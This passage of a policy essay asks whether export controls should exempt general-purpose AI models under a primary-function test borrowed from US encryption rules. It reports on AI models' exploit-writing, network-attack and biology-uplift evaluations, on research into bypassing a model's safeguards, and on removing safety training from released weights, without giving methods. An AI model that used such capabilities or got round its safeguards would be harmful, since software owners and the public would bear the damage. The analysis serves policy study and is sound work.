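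These benefits give companies a reason to describe their products narrowly. Suppose a company sells encrypted messaging software to small businesses. Described that way, the software looks like a chat app and stays on the list. If the company instead sells one version to garages, another to plumbers and a third to piano teachers, each version looks more like BIS's repair app, although the code might be identical apart from the logo. It is unclear from BIS's examples whether all the versions would qualify.

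Technical limits are a fairly good check against companies narrowing a product's function just to escape an annual report. A laptop that opens only one website is useless to most buyers, so a company is unlikely to build one for that reason. A limit that exists only in the product's description costs the company much less. In those cases, the main safeguards are BIS's power to ask for details and the risk of a penalty for misclassifying the product.

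### Penalties

No published BIS penalty appears to have depended on a dispute about an encryption product's primary function. The best-known encryption case involved Wind River Systems, an Intel subsidiary that paid $750,000 in 2014. According to BIS's *Penalty for Unauthorized Encryption Exports*, the company made 55 exports of operating software, worth $2.9 million, to governments and other customers in China, Russia, Israel and elsewhere between 2008 and 2011, and later disclosed them voluntarily. Goodwin's *Software Companies Now on Notice That Encryption Exports May Be Treated More Seriously* (2014) called this the first penalty the law firm knew of for unlicensed exports of encryption software that did not also involve a country under comprehensive sanctions, such as Cuba or Iran.

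The charges in BIS's *Wind River Systems, Inc. Order* concerned the customers, and the order lists 51 exports to government end users without a licence. Operating systems are in any case named on the encryption list. The Export Law Blog criticised the case because it found the definition of a government customer too vague to apply to, say, a privately owned company with a government charter.

The closest misclassification case involves lasers rather than encryption. In 2014, Photonics Industries, a laser manufacturer in New York State, sent 25 laser systems to China after mistakenly self-classifying them as EAR99. The systems were on the control list, and the company settled for $350,000, according to Mondaq's *Product Misclassification Results In Laser Manufacturer Settling With BIS For Apparent Export Control Violations*.

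Even a product correctly classified as EAR99 cannot be exported freely to every customer. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports a $1.5 million settlement with the German engineering company Exyte in January 2026. The case involved more than 800 items, including EAR99 goods, sent to a Chinese chip maker on the Entity List, the US list of organisations that face special export restrictions.

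The lack of cases about primary function is only weak evidence that exporters apply the test correctly. A company that wrongly places its product outside the encryption list files nothing, so BIS has little chance of noticing. For an ordinary product, the mistake may be only a missing annual report, which BIS would have little reason to pursue.

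## The argument for exempting general-purpose models, and whether they have a primary function

The argument for giving general-purpose AI models a similar exemption runs as follows:

1. Export controls should cover only items whose main function is the hazard.
2. The main function of a general-purpose AI model is something else, such as answering questions and doing tasks.
3. The model's hazardous uses are incidental to that function.
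4. Export controls should therefore exempt the model, as they exempt a vending machine that uses encryption.

Premise 2 corresponds to Note 4's condition on a product's primary function, and premise 3 to its supporting condition. Premise 1 goes further than Note 4, which left laptops on the encryption list even though people don't buy them mainly for encryption. Premise 1 is closer to the replacement for Note 4 that technology companies proposed in 2010 and BIS did not adopt. A developer who cites the vending machine as a precedent therefore needs a principle that isn't in the encryption rule.

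The word "only" in premise 1 is essential. Without it, a government could control items made for harm and other items too, so the premise would imply nothing about general-purpose models.

### Reasons for an exemption

Restricting a widely useful tool hurts many people who would never misuse it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI developer, to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, Anthropic suspended both models for every customer to be sure of complying, so American customers, whom the order did not mention, also lost access.

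A purpose test could also reduce paperwork for officials and companies. In 2010 the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the encryption rules led to few licence applications but much classifying and reporting. TechAmerica, a technology trade group, told BIS that officials had to search a mass of redundant data for "small nuggets of critical information". A government that reviewed every chatbot and coding assistant might have the same problem, especially since developers often revise their products.

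The paperwork argument is stronger for products than for the models they are built on. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so reviewing each of those models would take much less work. BIS also found ways to reduce paperwork that did not depend on Note 4. It expected the 2010 rule's simpler procedures for items that stayed on the list to cut the number of six-monthly sales reports from 400 a year to fewer than 100, and to cut licence applications for encryption technology by about 60 per cent.

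The precedent gives the argument some support, since the Wassenaar states all accepted that a product could contain strong encryption and still not belong on the encryption list. The chip makers went further and took the Clinton administration's relief for mass-market products as an admission that such encryption was "not worthy of control" and that controlling it was not feasible. An AI developer could make the same claim about models that people already use around the world.

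### Who has argued for something similar

Nobody seems to have proposed a primary-function test for AI models by name. Several people and groups have proposed something similar, most of them in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. The agency received more than 300 comments after asking the public about "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download (NTIA, 2024).

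Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, came closest. *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (Castro, 2024) compared AI models to encryption and to cars. John Dillinger used getaway cars to rob banks, and the government responded by strengthening law enforcement rather than banning cars. Castro recommended regulating particular high-risk uses of AI. For example, Castro preferred Department of Transportation safety rules for self-driving vehicles to broad rules on image-recognition systems with thousands of potential uses.

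The car example fits premises 2 and 3 well, since a car is for transport and few drivers rob banks. But Castro opposed regulating the development and sharing of models at all, and did not suggest that governments should sort models by their main function. Under a purpose test, officials still classify each item, and a model built to break into computers would remain subject to export controls.

Castro's account of encryption policy also has little to do with purpose. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann published Pretty Good Privacy, a program for signing and encrypting files and messages. The US government investigated him for violating export controls but eventually dropped the case. Castro concludes that the restrictions were impractical, because bad actors could get encryption anyway, and that they harmed American users and businesses. But the program's purpose was encryption, so it would fail any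 primary-function test, and premise 1 would leave Castro's main example of a misguided control in place.

Other comments to NTIA were less directly related to the argument. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2024) objected to the definition of "dual-use foundation models" in President Biden's executive order on AI. It warned that officials could read one category, models that could evade human control through deception, to include essentially any general-purpose system. This objection to an overly broad capability test is much like the complaints about encryption controls in the 1990s. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also treats AI as a general-purpose technology, but uses that to argue that risk does not depend mainly on whether a model is open or closed. The *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024) warns that export controls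 on models could harm economic growth, democratic values and people's safety.

The security professionals who objected to the June 2026 controls based their case on the capability itself. In an open letter, 54 of them conceded that Anthropic's models were "quite good at finding flaws and weaponizing exploits", as Poireault reported, but argued that any secure coding assistant has to be able to find insecure code and that other models, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could already do it. They also thought that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous. If a new model could do something dangerous that no existing model could, their point about other models would no longer apply, but the argument from primary function still would, because the new model would have the same purposes as the old ones.

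### Whether controls should cover only items made for harm

Premise 1 conflicts with the basic idea of a dual-use list, because the main function of a dual-use item is, almost by definition, not the hazardous one. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2026) reads the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the current EAR, as authorising controls on dual-use technologies such as commercial AI.

Export officials often deal with this by setting a technical threshold. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) contains one for milling and turning machines with five or more axes, based on how precisely the machine can return to the same position. For machines with less than a metre of travel, the threshold is 1.1 micrometres. A machine that meets it is on the list whether its owner makes car parts or missile parts. BIS can move a threshold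 when civilian needs grow. In the same rule, it raised the bandwidth threshold for signal analysers, which measure radio signals, from 85 to 170 megahertz to make room for a newer Wi-Fi standard.

Even the chip makers did not ask for premise 1 in full. They wanted a "specifically designed" test for weapons, so that an ordinary chip would not count as a munition merely because it worked in one. For civilian encryption items, they asked for a list based on "specified properties, functions and capabilities". They also asked BIS to extend Note 4 to chips whose main function was not encryption, but as an alternative or interim measure in case the list took too long.

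It is easier to defend the weaker premise that governments should treat items made for harm more strictly than items that are merely capable of it. BIS does this within the encryption list, limiting code-breaking technology more tightly than most other encryption technology. But this premise supports lighter controls on general-purpose models, not an exemption. Such controls can be very light. According to TechAmerica, many products were on the encryption list only so that the government could learn what they did and where they went.

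### Three accounts of a model's primary function

A description of an item's function normally excludes some uses. A vending machine is for selling drinks, so an official can check whether its encryption does anything else. If a general-purpose model's function is "answering questions and doing tasks," it covers almost anything a computer program could do. Explaining how to grow a dangerous virus is answering a question, and breaking into a network is a task. The model's hazardous uses are then examples of its function, which makes it hard to call them incidental.

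One response is that a general-purpose model has no primary function, since translating contracts is no more its purpose than writing software is. On a literal reading of Note 4, such a model would not qualify for the exclusion. It might meet the condition that an item's primary function not be a forbidden one, but it would fail the condition that the item's encryption support its primary function, because it has none.

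The 2017 text leads to a similar problem. Any encryption in such an item would serve a non-primary function, so the exporter would have to ask whether the encrypting component belonged on the list by itself. The equivalent question for an AI model is whether the hazardous capability would justify control if sold as a separate product. A capability such as breaking into networks probably would, since the Bureau of Industry and Security already names tools for network vulnerability and penetration testing as examples of information security products.

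Alternatively, the model might have a very broad function, such as general assistance. BIS takes this approach when it describes the laptop's main function as general-purpose computing. Premise 2 is then true, because general assistance is not hacking or making weapons, but it is equally true of every general-purpose model, however dangerous. Anthropic presented Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, with extra safeguards in Fable 5 for areas such as cybersecurity. Both are for general assistance, so a primary-function test can't distinguish them, even though a user can get much more dangerous help from Mythos 5.

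The most natural view is that each deployment has its own function. A railway company might use a model to answer questions about tickets while a software company uses the same model to review code. Castro mentions that a non-profit could adapt an open model for health care or education. BIS classifies finished products similarly, so an encryption library and the vending machine that uses it can have different classifications.

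This account might support exempting the ticket assistant, but not the model inside it. The difference matters most when a developer exports weights, because the recipient gets the model without the railway company's restrictions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) told NTIA that people who have a model's weights can undo its safety training fairly easily and cheaply. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

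A developer might try to narrow a model's function through its licence. Castro notes that the terms for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, prohibit illegal activity and uses that risk death or injury. Such terms are evidence of what the developer wants, but BIS judges a product's purpose by its features, and a model that can still do everything its licence prohibits has the features of a general-purpose item.

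### How the encryption rule treats general-purpose items

The encryption list does not settle the status of model weights, which are just numbers and don't encrypt anything. To copy the rule for AI, a government would have to put hazardous capabilities in the place of encryption:

| Encryption rule | Matching rule for AI |
|---|---|
| Encryption with keys longer than 56 bits | A hazardous capability above a set level |
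| Products for information security, such as code-breaking tools | Models built for the hazard, such as a model for breaking into networks |
| Computers and other items that mainly process information | General-purpose models |
| Communication and networking systems | No obvious equivalent |
| Vending machines, whose encryption only helps to sell drinks | Products whose hazardous capability only helps with one harmless job |

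A faithful copy of the encryption exclusion would therefore keep general-purpose models under control, because they are more like laptops than vending machines. The wording of 5A002.a.3 supports this, since it covers items with information processing as a primary function, and processing information is all that a language model does.

The rule does release some general-purpose computers, under an exclusion that the Wassenaar states agreed in December 2014 for standard encryption built into a mass-market processor. According to BIS's *Decontrol*, standard encryption also qualifies if it is an integral part of an operating system that is not itself on the list, or if it only helps to run and maintain the equipment. These conditions concern how ordinary or limited the encryption is, not what the computer is for.

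The open letter of June 2026 fits this exclusion much better than it fits Note 4. The signatories argued that the capability was ordinary because several other models had it. A government could exempt a model on that ground without working out its primary function, but it would need a way to decide which capabilities are ordinary. Encryption has published standards that an official can look up, but hazardous capabilities have none, so someone would have to test and compare the models.

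### Whether the reason for listing computers applies to models

A developer can reply that this comparison relies on the wording of the encryption rule, not its purpose. BIS does not object to general-purpose tools as such. Computers are presumably on the list because their encryption can protect any communication, while the encryption in a vending machine protects only reports about drinks. If general-purpose models pose no similar risk, their generality should not count against them.

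The developer could add that hazardous capabilities differ from encryption. A laptop can apply the same encryption to any message, whoever sends it. A model's knowledge of viruses is used mainly when someone asks about viruses, and the developer can train the model to refuse those requests.

This reply is probably right about why computers are on the list, but the same reason applies to capable models. The encryption in a laptop is a concern because the user decides what to do with it. Someone with a capable model that lacks safeguards can likewise use its ability to find flaws on any software they choose. Few users would do so, but that doesn't help the developer's case. Most people who encrypt their messages are not hiding crimes either, and BIS has never made the share of harmful users a test.

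Safeguards weaken the comparison, because a model that reliably refused dangerous requests would give its users much less than it was capable of. But an exemption on that basis would depend on how well the safeguards work, not on the model's main purpose. Anthropic believed that the June 2026 order came from research on a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It answered that the technique had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. If Anthropic was right about the origin of the order, both sides were arguing about what users could make the model do rather than about its primary function.

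The reason for listing computers may be stronger for models in one respect. A basic laptop can use the same standard encryption as a powerful one, but a model's specialised skills may well improve with its general ability. CNAS pointed out in 2024 that the best coding models either were the most capable general-purpose models or derived from them. If hazardous skills follow the same pattern, an exemption for generality would exempt some of the models that governments have most reason to worry about.

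The developer's reply succeeds for a model with no serious hazardous capability. A weak model can be as general as a strong one, but letting people use it as they like does little harm. The encryption rule's 56-bit threshold is similar, since 5A002.a does not cover a computer with weaker encryption than that, whatever its function.

A developer could instead argue that the encryption rule is wrong about computers, as the chip makers did in 2010. That position is consistent, but it leaves the developer unable to rely on much of the precedent. The same rule controls laptops and exempts vending machines, so a developer who rejects the first decision needs another reason to extend the second to AI. The best reason is that restricting a useful tool has drawbacks. In encryption policy, though, governments mostly addressed those drawbacks through licence exceptions and mass-market relief, which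 let companies sell laptops in most countries without exempting them for their purpose.

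## Whether a model's hazardous capabilities are incidental

A developer who wants an exemption modelled on the encryption rule has to show that a model's hazardous uses are incidental to its main function. "Incidental" could mean at least four things:

- rare, in that people seldom use the capability to do harm;
- unintended, in that the developer did not set out to create it;
- subordinate, in that it does nothing except help with another function;
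- removable, in that the product would work just as well without it.

A vending machine is off the encryption list because its encryption is subordinate, as Note 4's supporting condition required. The condition did not depend on how often the encryption ran, who had wanted it or whether the product could do without it. The encryption may run every time the machine reports its stock, and an engineer put it there on purpose. It is removable to some extent, since a machine without it would still sell drinks, but outsiders could read its reports.

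A developer could still argue that a model should be exempt because its hazardous capabilities are rare, unintended or removable, but would have to defend those reasons mostly on grounds other than the encryption rule.

### What people use chatbots for

Two AI companies have published large studies of how people use their models. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on a representative sample of about 1.1 million conversations with OpenAI's chatbot from May 2024 to June 2025. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80 per cent of the conversations, and computer programming made up a relatively small share. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of the study, puts practical guidance at about 29 per cent and seeking information and writing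 at 24 per cent each.

In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations with its model Claude into more than 30 categories by what they produced. The most common outputs were explanations (17 per cent of conversations), documents and reports (15 per cent) and guidance (11 per cent). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. These figures cover Anthropic's chat and Cowork products but not Claude Code, its tool for programmers.

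Both studies support the claim that people mainly use general-purpose models for ordinary work and everyday questions, but their categories describe topics and products, not harm. A question about how a virus spreads would count as seeking information, or as an explanation, whether a student or a terrorist asked it. Serious misuse is probably a tiny share of use, because few people want to build a weapon, but neither set of categories measures it.

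A capability's share of use also depends on who has access to the model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, the company did not release it to the public but gave access to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. For those users, looking for security flaws was the model's ordinary use. If Anthropic had offered the same model to everyone, that work would probably have been a small fraction of its use, even though its capabilities would have been the same.

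Shares of use also vary over time. In Anthropic's data, personal conversations rose from around 35 per cent of chat and Cowork use on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An official who classified models by their actual use would have to choose which period and which users to count. BIS avoids this problem with vending machines by asking what one would be used for.

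Counting conversations can also be misleading when one request starts a lot of work. Among conversations that produced a blog post, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. A single harmful request among billions of messages could likewise keep a model running for hours.

### Why rare misuse can dominate expected harm

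Even if serious misuse is extremely rare, it could account for most of the harm that a model is likely to cause. The expected harm from one kind of problem in a year is:

H = N × s × p × L

N is the number of times people use the model, s is the share of those uses that involve the problem, p is the probability that such a use causes a loss that would not otherwise have happened, and L is the size of the loss. The table compares everyday mistakes, such as a wrong train time, with requests for help with a serious attack. The number of uses comes from the 2.5 billion messages a day that UNU reports for ChatGPT. The other figures are illustrative.

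| | Everyday mistakes | Help with a serious attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a year (N) | 912.5 billion | 912.5 billion |
| Share of uses (s) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance of causing a loss (p) | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Loss each time (L) | $1 | $10 billion |
| Expected harm a year (H) | $0.9 billion | $9.1 billion |

On these figures, people ask for help with an attack about 91,000 times a year, and this leads to slightly less than one extra attack. Such requests are 10,000 times rarer than everyday mistakes but account for about 91 per cent of the expected harm.

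The result depends heavily on p and L, which usage studies don't measure. If only one attack request in 10 million led to an extra attack, the expected harm from attacks would fall to about $90 million, a tenth of the expected harm from everyday mistakes. Even the original figures would not be enough to justify an export control, because a control might prevent few of the attacks while destroying some of the model's value to users. If the average message were worth five cents to its user, ChatGPT's messages would be worth about $46 billion a year. Still, the calculation shows that a model isn't necessarily safe to exempt just because hardly anyone misuses it.

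### How Mythos Preview learned to attack software

Mythos Preview is the clearest evidence that a hazardous capability can be unintended. Anthropic (2026) announced it as a general-purpose model and wrote that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

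Mythos Preview was much more capable than Anthropic's previous models, especially at writing exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a flaw to make software do something its owner has not allowed. In one test, the models tried to exploit flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from websites. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway on 29 more attempts. In another test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 only once. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control of the program's behaviour, on ten fully patched targets.

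The Firefox result is less general than the count suggests. Anthropic later standardized the test with 250 trials, and almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. The test also left out some of the browser's protections, including the one that isolates web content from the rest of the computer. Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models when Anthropic removed the two easiest flaws.

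The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which the institute tested a month later, finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulated network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

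These networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

An outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure about the model's advantage in finding flaws. Companies that used it reported many more flaws than before, but they had also started spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring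 data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

### Whether lack of intent is a good reason for an exemption

Anthropic's account of where the abilities came from is plausible, since rival models improved at the same tasks over the same period. But outsiders can't fully check it. Anthropic describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public, private and AI-generated material, which could easily include a lot of writing about computer security. A company can truthfully deny that it trained a model specifically to attack software even if the model learned a great deal from that writing.

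Even if the account is completely accurate, the developer exports a finished model, not a training plan, and can test what the model does before exporting it. Anthropic knew enough about Mythos Preview in April to withhold it from general release. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) names the model's skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons.

The argument that a model's hazardous capabilities are incidental also becomes weaker with each new model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* pointed out that the danger came from general improvements that every other leading developer was also pursuing. A developer that makes a model much better at programming should now expect it to get better at exploiting programs too, even if the developer doesn't want that result.

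If a model's hazardous capability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, the developer may be unable to remove it without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

### Help with biology

The evidence on biological weapons is more limited. For Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic asked biologists with doctoral-level training, but no background in weapons or biodefence, to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The virus already had a published method. Participants had 16 hours of working time. Six used only the internet, ten had help from Opus 4.6 and 12 had help from a version of Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards. Anthropic also ran the model by itself five times, with extra software tools.

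Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have made the procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, and those written with Opus 4.6 had 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the internet-only group. The model working alone averaged 4.0. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 as notable, and no group averaged that low. The best protocol in the Mythos Preview group still had two critical failures.

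The trial was small, and Anthropic ran it on its own model. In an earlier trial, people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than with Opus 4.6. The comparison is not exact, because that group had four days instead of three to use its 16 hours, but it is a reason not to read too much into differences of one or two failures. Anthropic also stresses that even a perfect written protocol would be difficult to carry out in a laboratory.

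In a separate exercise, more than a dozen experts rated how much the model could help someone who wanted to cause a biological or chemical disaster. The median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. The experts were most impressed by its ability to condense weeks of reading across several fields into one session. They criticised it for tending to produce over-complicated plans and for stating guesses as confidently as established facts.

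The biological capability also looks like a by-product of general skill, because an honest scientist would want the same help with reading. However, the trial gives less reason to call it a serious hazard. A government could reasonably decide that Mythos Preview's help with biology was not dangerous enough to control, and then it would not need to ask whether that help was incidental.

### Whether the capability only serves another function

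A model's user can ask for a hazardous capability directly, whereas a vending machine's owner cannot tell it to encrypt a private letter. Carlini and colleagues looked for new flaws by giving Mythos Preview a program and a place to run it, and in effect asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, picked out possible flaws, ran the program to check them, and produced a report demonstrating how to exploit whatever it found. The exploit was part of what the user asked for, not a step towards some other product.

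Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take control of a program remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

A hazardous capability is sometimes subordinate to a model's primary function. A coding assistant that checks its own code for flaws uses that capability only to write better software. But a model that can also attack other people's code would fail the supporting condition, as the video recorder with encrypted calls did.

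A developer might answer that finding flaws is part of software engineering, so the capability supports the model's main function even when a user asks for it directly. Repairing and attacking a program require much of the same knowledge. In a common type of flaw, for example, a program writes data outside the memory set aside for it. Defenders and attackers both need to know which input causes this, whether to block it or to send it. Carlini and colleagues report that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

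Even a patch can help attackers, because once a company publishes it, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes the patch as a roadmap to the bug, which attackers can use against computers that do not yet have the patch.

Writing an exploit takes more skill than finding a flaw, so the two abilities can develop at different speeds. A month before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. If a model were good at repairing software but poor at attacking it, its hazardous capabilities would be easier to defend as incidental, although it would still show attackers where the flaws are.

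Exploit writing also has defensive uses. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, which saves a program's maintainers from chasing false alarms. Epoch AI attributes part of Mythos Preview's low false-alarm rate to this skill. Working exploits may also help defenders decide which flaws to fix first. These uses make the capability more valuable, but they don't make it subordinate, because the same exploit can help repair a program or break into one, depending on what the user does with it.

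The best counterexample from the encryption rule is BIS's example of a car repair app, which BIS releases from control even though the app's messages could presumably be about anything. But those messages go only to a mechanic, whereas a general-purpose model will examine any program its user supplies unless the developer prevents it.

Developers try to stop the public from using hazardous capabilities for their own sake. Anthropic divides security requests into three groups. It expects that people will almost never have an innocent reason to ask for a computer worm, will sometimes have one to ask for an exploit, and will often have one to ask for help finding flaws. For models on general release, it planned to block requests for worms and, in many or most cases, requests for exploits. It blocked none of the three for the vetted organisations that used Mythos Preview, because they needed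 the capability for defence. Safeguards sometimes fail, and people who have a model's weights can often remove them. If blocking always worked, the public could not use the capability for its own sake, and the model would be closer to the vending machine.

### Filtering hazardous knowledge out of training data

Developers may be able to keep some hazardous knowledge out of a model more thoroughly by excluding it from the training data than by removing it after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained some on all the text and others on a version from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

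The filter worked in two stages. The researchers first used a language model to draw up a list of terms from 24,453 scientific documents on hazardous biology. Any training document with two or more of those terms then went to a classifier, which labelled its content as concerning or not. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering with the classifier took less than one per cent of the computing used for training.

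The researchers tested the models with questions on biology that is related to weapons research but harmless to ask about. When the models had to judge each possible answer without comparing it to the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. On general knowledge and common sense, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on unrelated text, as a business might do to adapt a model, did not restore the knowledge either. The same training quickly weakened another safeguard called circuit breaking, which developers add to a finished model to disrupt how it handles a dangerous topic.

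The protection has limits, some of them important for export controls. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every attack. They also consider 10,000 steps fairly modest, since anyone able to run a hundred could probably run more. Collecting suitable text may be the greater obstacle. The datasets and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create, which a foreign government could easily afford but a lone amateur might not.

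It is also unclear how far the result applies to the most capable models. The models in the experiment were small and deliberately undertrained, and the tests measured knowledge through multiple-choice questions, not the ability to carry out a project. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless texts. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports their finding that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. But Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

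Some developers of specialised biological models already filter their training data. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and ESM3-open's developers excluded a large set of viral proteins. These examples show that a developer can release a useful model after deliberately leaving out part of its subject, although neither model is a general-purpose chatbot.

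*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes filtering as a trade-off between missing some dangerous content and discarding some useful content. It proposes concentrating knowledge of a subject in a particular part of the model during training, so that the developer can erase that part afterwards. In a test with Wikipedia biology articles, this method removed the target knowledge with less damage to the model's other knowledge than filtering did. A developer could in principle keep a complete copy of the model for trusted laboratories and export a copy with the knowledge erased.

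If a developer removed knowledge that virologists use to make vaccines, the model would still become less useful to them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that run their own models could give trusted users a separate database of such knowledge. Developers might then be able to remove the capability for most users with little loss of usefulness, though not for everyone.

A developer's ability to remove a hazardous capability doesn't strengthen the case for exempting a model that still has it. If the developer could easily remove the capability but doesn't, officials may well ask why they should exempt the model. A model needs no exemption for that hazard once the capability has been successfully removed. Distributors of Kerberos did something similar in the 1990s, when they removed its cryptographic code to stay outside the export rules.

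### Whether filtering could work for software security

No published experiment seems to have filtered training data to make a model worse at attacking software. The work on biology gives some reasons to expect this to be harder than it is for biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

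Attacking software falls partly on each side of that distinction. It requires some precise knowledge, such as known ways to get around a particular operating system's defences, and a developer could probably filter out many documents that teach this. But a model also has to follow complicated code, notice mistakes and keep testing ideas until one works. It can learn those skills from ordinary programs, bug reports and patches. Patches can also teach it how software fails, because they can reveal the flaws they fix.

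Mythos Preview's discoveries also suggest that removing descriptions of known attacks from training data would not be enough. The model found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. An attacker could combine two mistakes, each harmless alone, to crash a computer remotely. Nobody had described the flaw before, so the model could not have copied it from its training data. Removing published attack techniques might make the model slower at turning such a flaw into an exploit, but would probably leave much of its ability to find the flaw.

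A stricter filter would have to remove a lot of ordinary programming material, which would make the model worse at the work most programmers want from it. It would also take a useful tool away from defenders. According to Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026), Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 security flaws in Firefox 150 before attackers could use them. A model that could no longer find such flaws would be safer to export, but Mozilla could not have used it for this work.

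## Purpose tests in other technology controls

Besides encryption, regulators have tried purpose tests on AI systems, AI chips, tools for breaking into computers and software that analyses satellite images. Under some rules, the evidence of purpose is what the seller states in its instructions or advertising, and under others it is the product's design. The most important question for general-purpose AI models is whether these tests worked alone or needed a second limit based on what the item could do.

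### The EU AI Act and intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act governs the sale and use of AI within the EU, not exports, but the European Commission's original proposal in April 2021 relied on purpose even more than the encryption rules do. A provider's duties depended mainly on the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intended, as shown by its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A system for ranking job applicants was "high-risk", so its provider had to manage risks, keep technical records and arrange for human oversight. The provider of a system for recommending films had none of those duties, even if the system used the same methods.

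The proposal did not explain how to treat systems with no particular purpose. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the member states' negotiations in the Council of the EU, suggested excluding such systems unless someone used them in a high-risk application. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the draft's explanation that systems with generally applicable functions, such as translation or question answering, "should not be considered as having an intended purpose".

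Slovenia's draft thus treated generality as a reason for exemption, as the American chip makers had wanted BIS to do in 2010. It would have moved most of the compliance work to the companies that built products on general-purpose systems. A small firm that turned a language model into a recruitment tool would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, even if it knew little about how the developer had trained the model.

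The Council changed direction in 2022. France, the next chair, proposed duties for general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, and the member states adopted a version of this that December, under the Czech chair. Their text still included an exemption based on purpose. A provider could avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. The developer of a popular chatbot would probably have found the last condition hard to meet.

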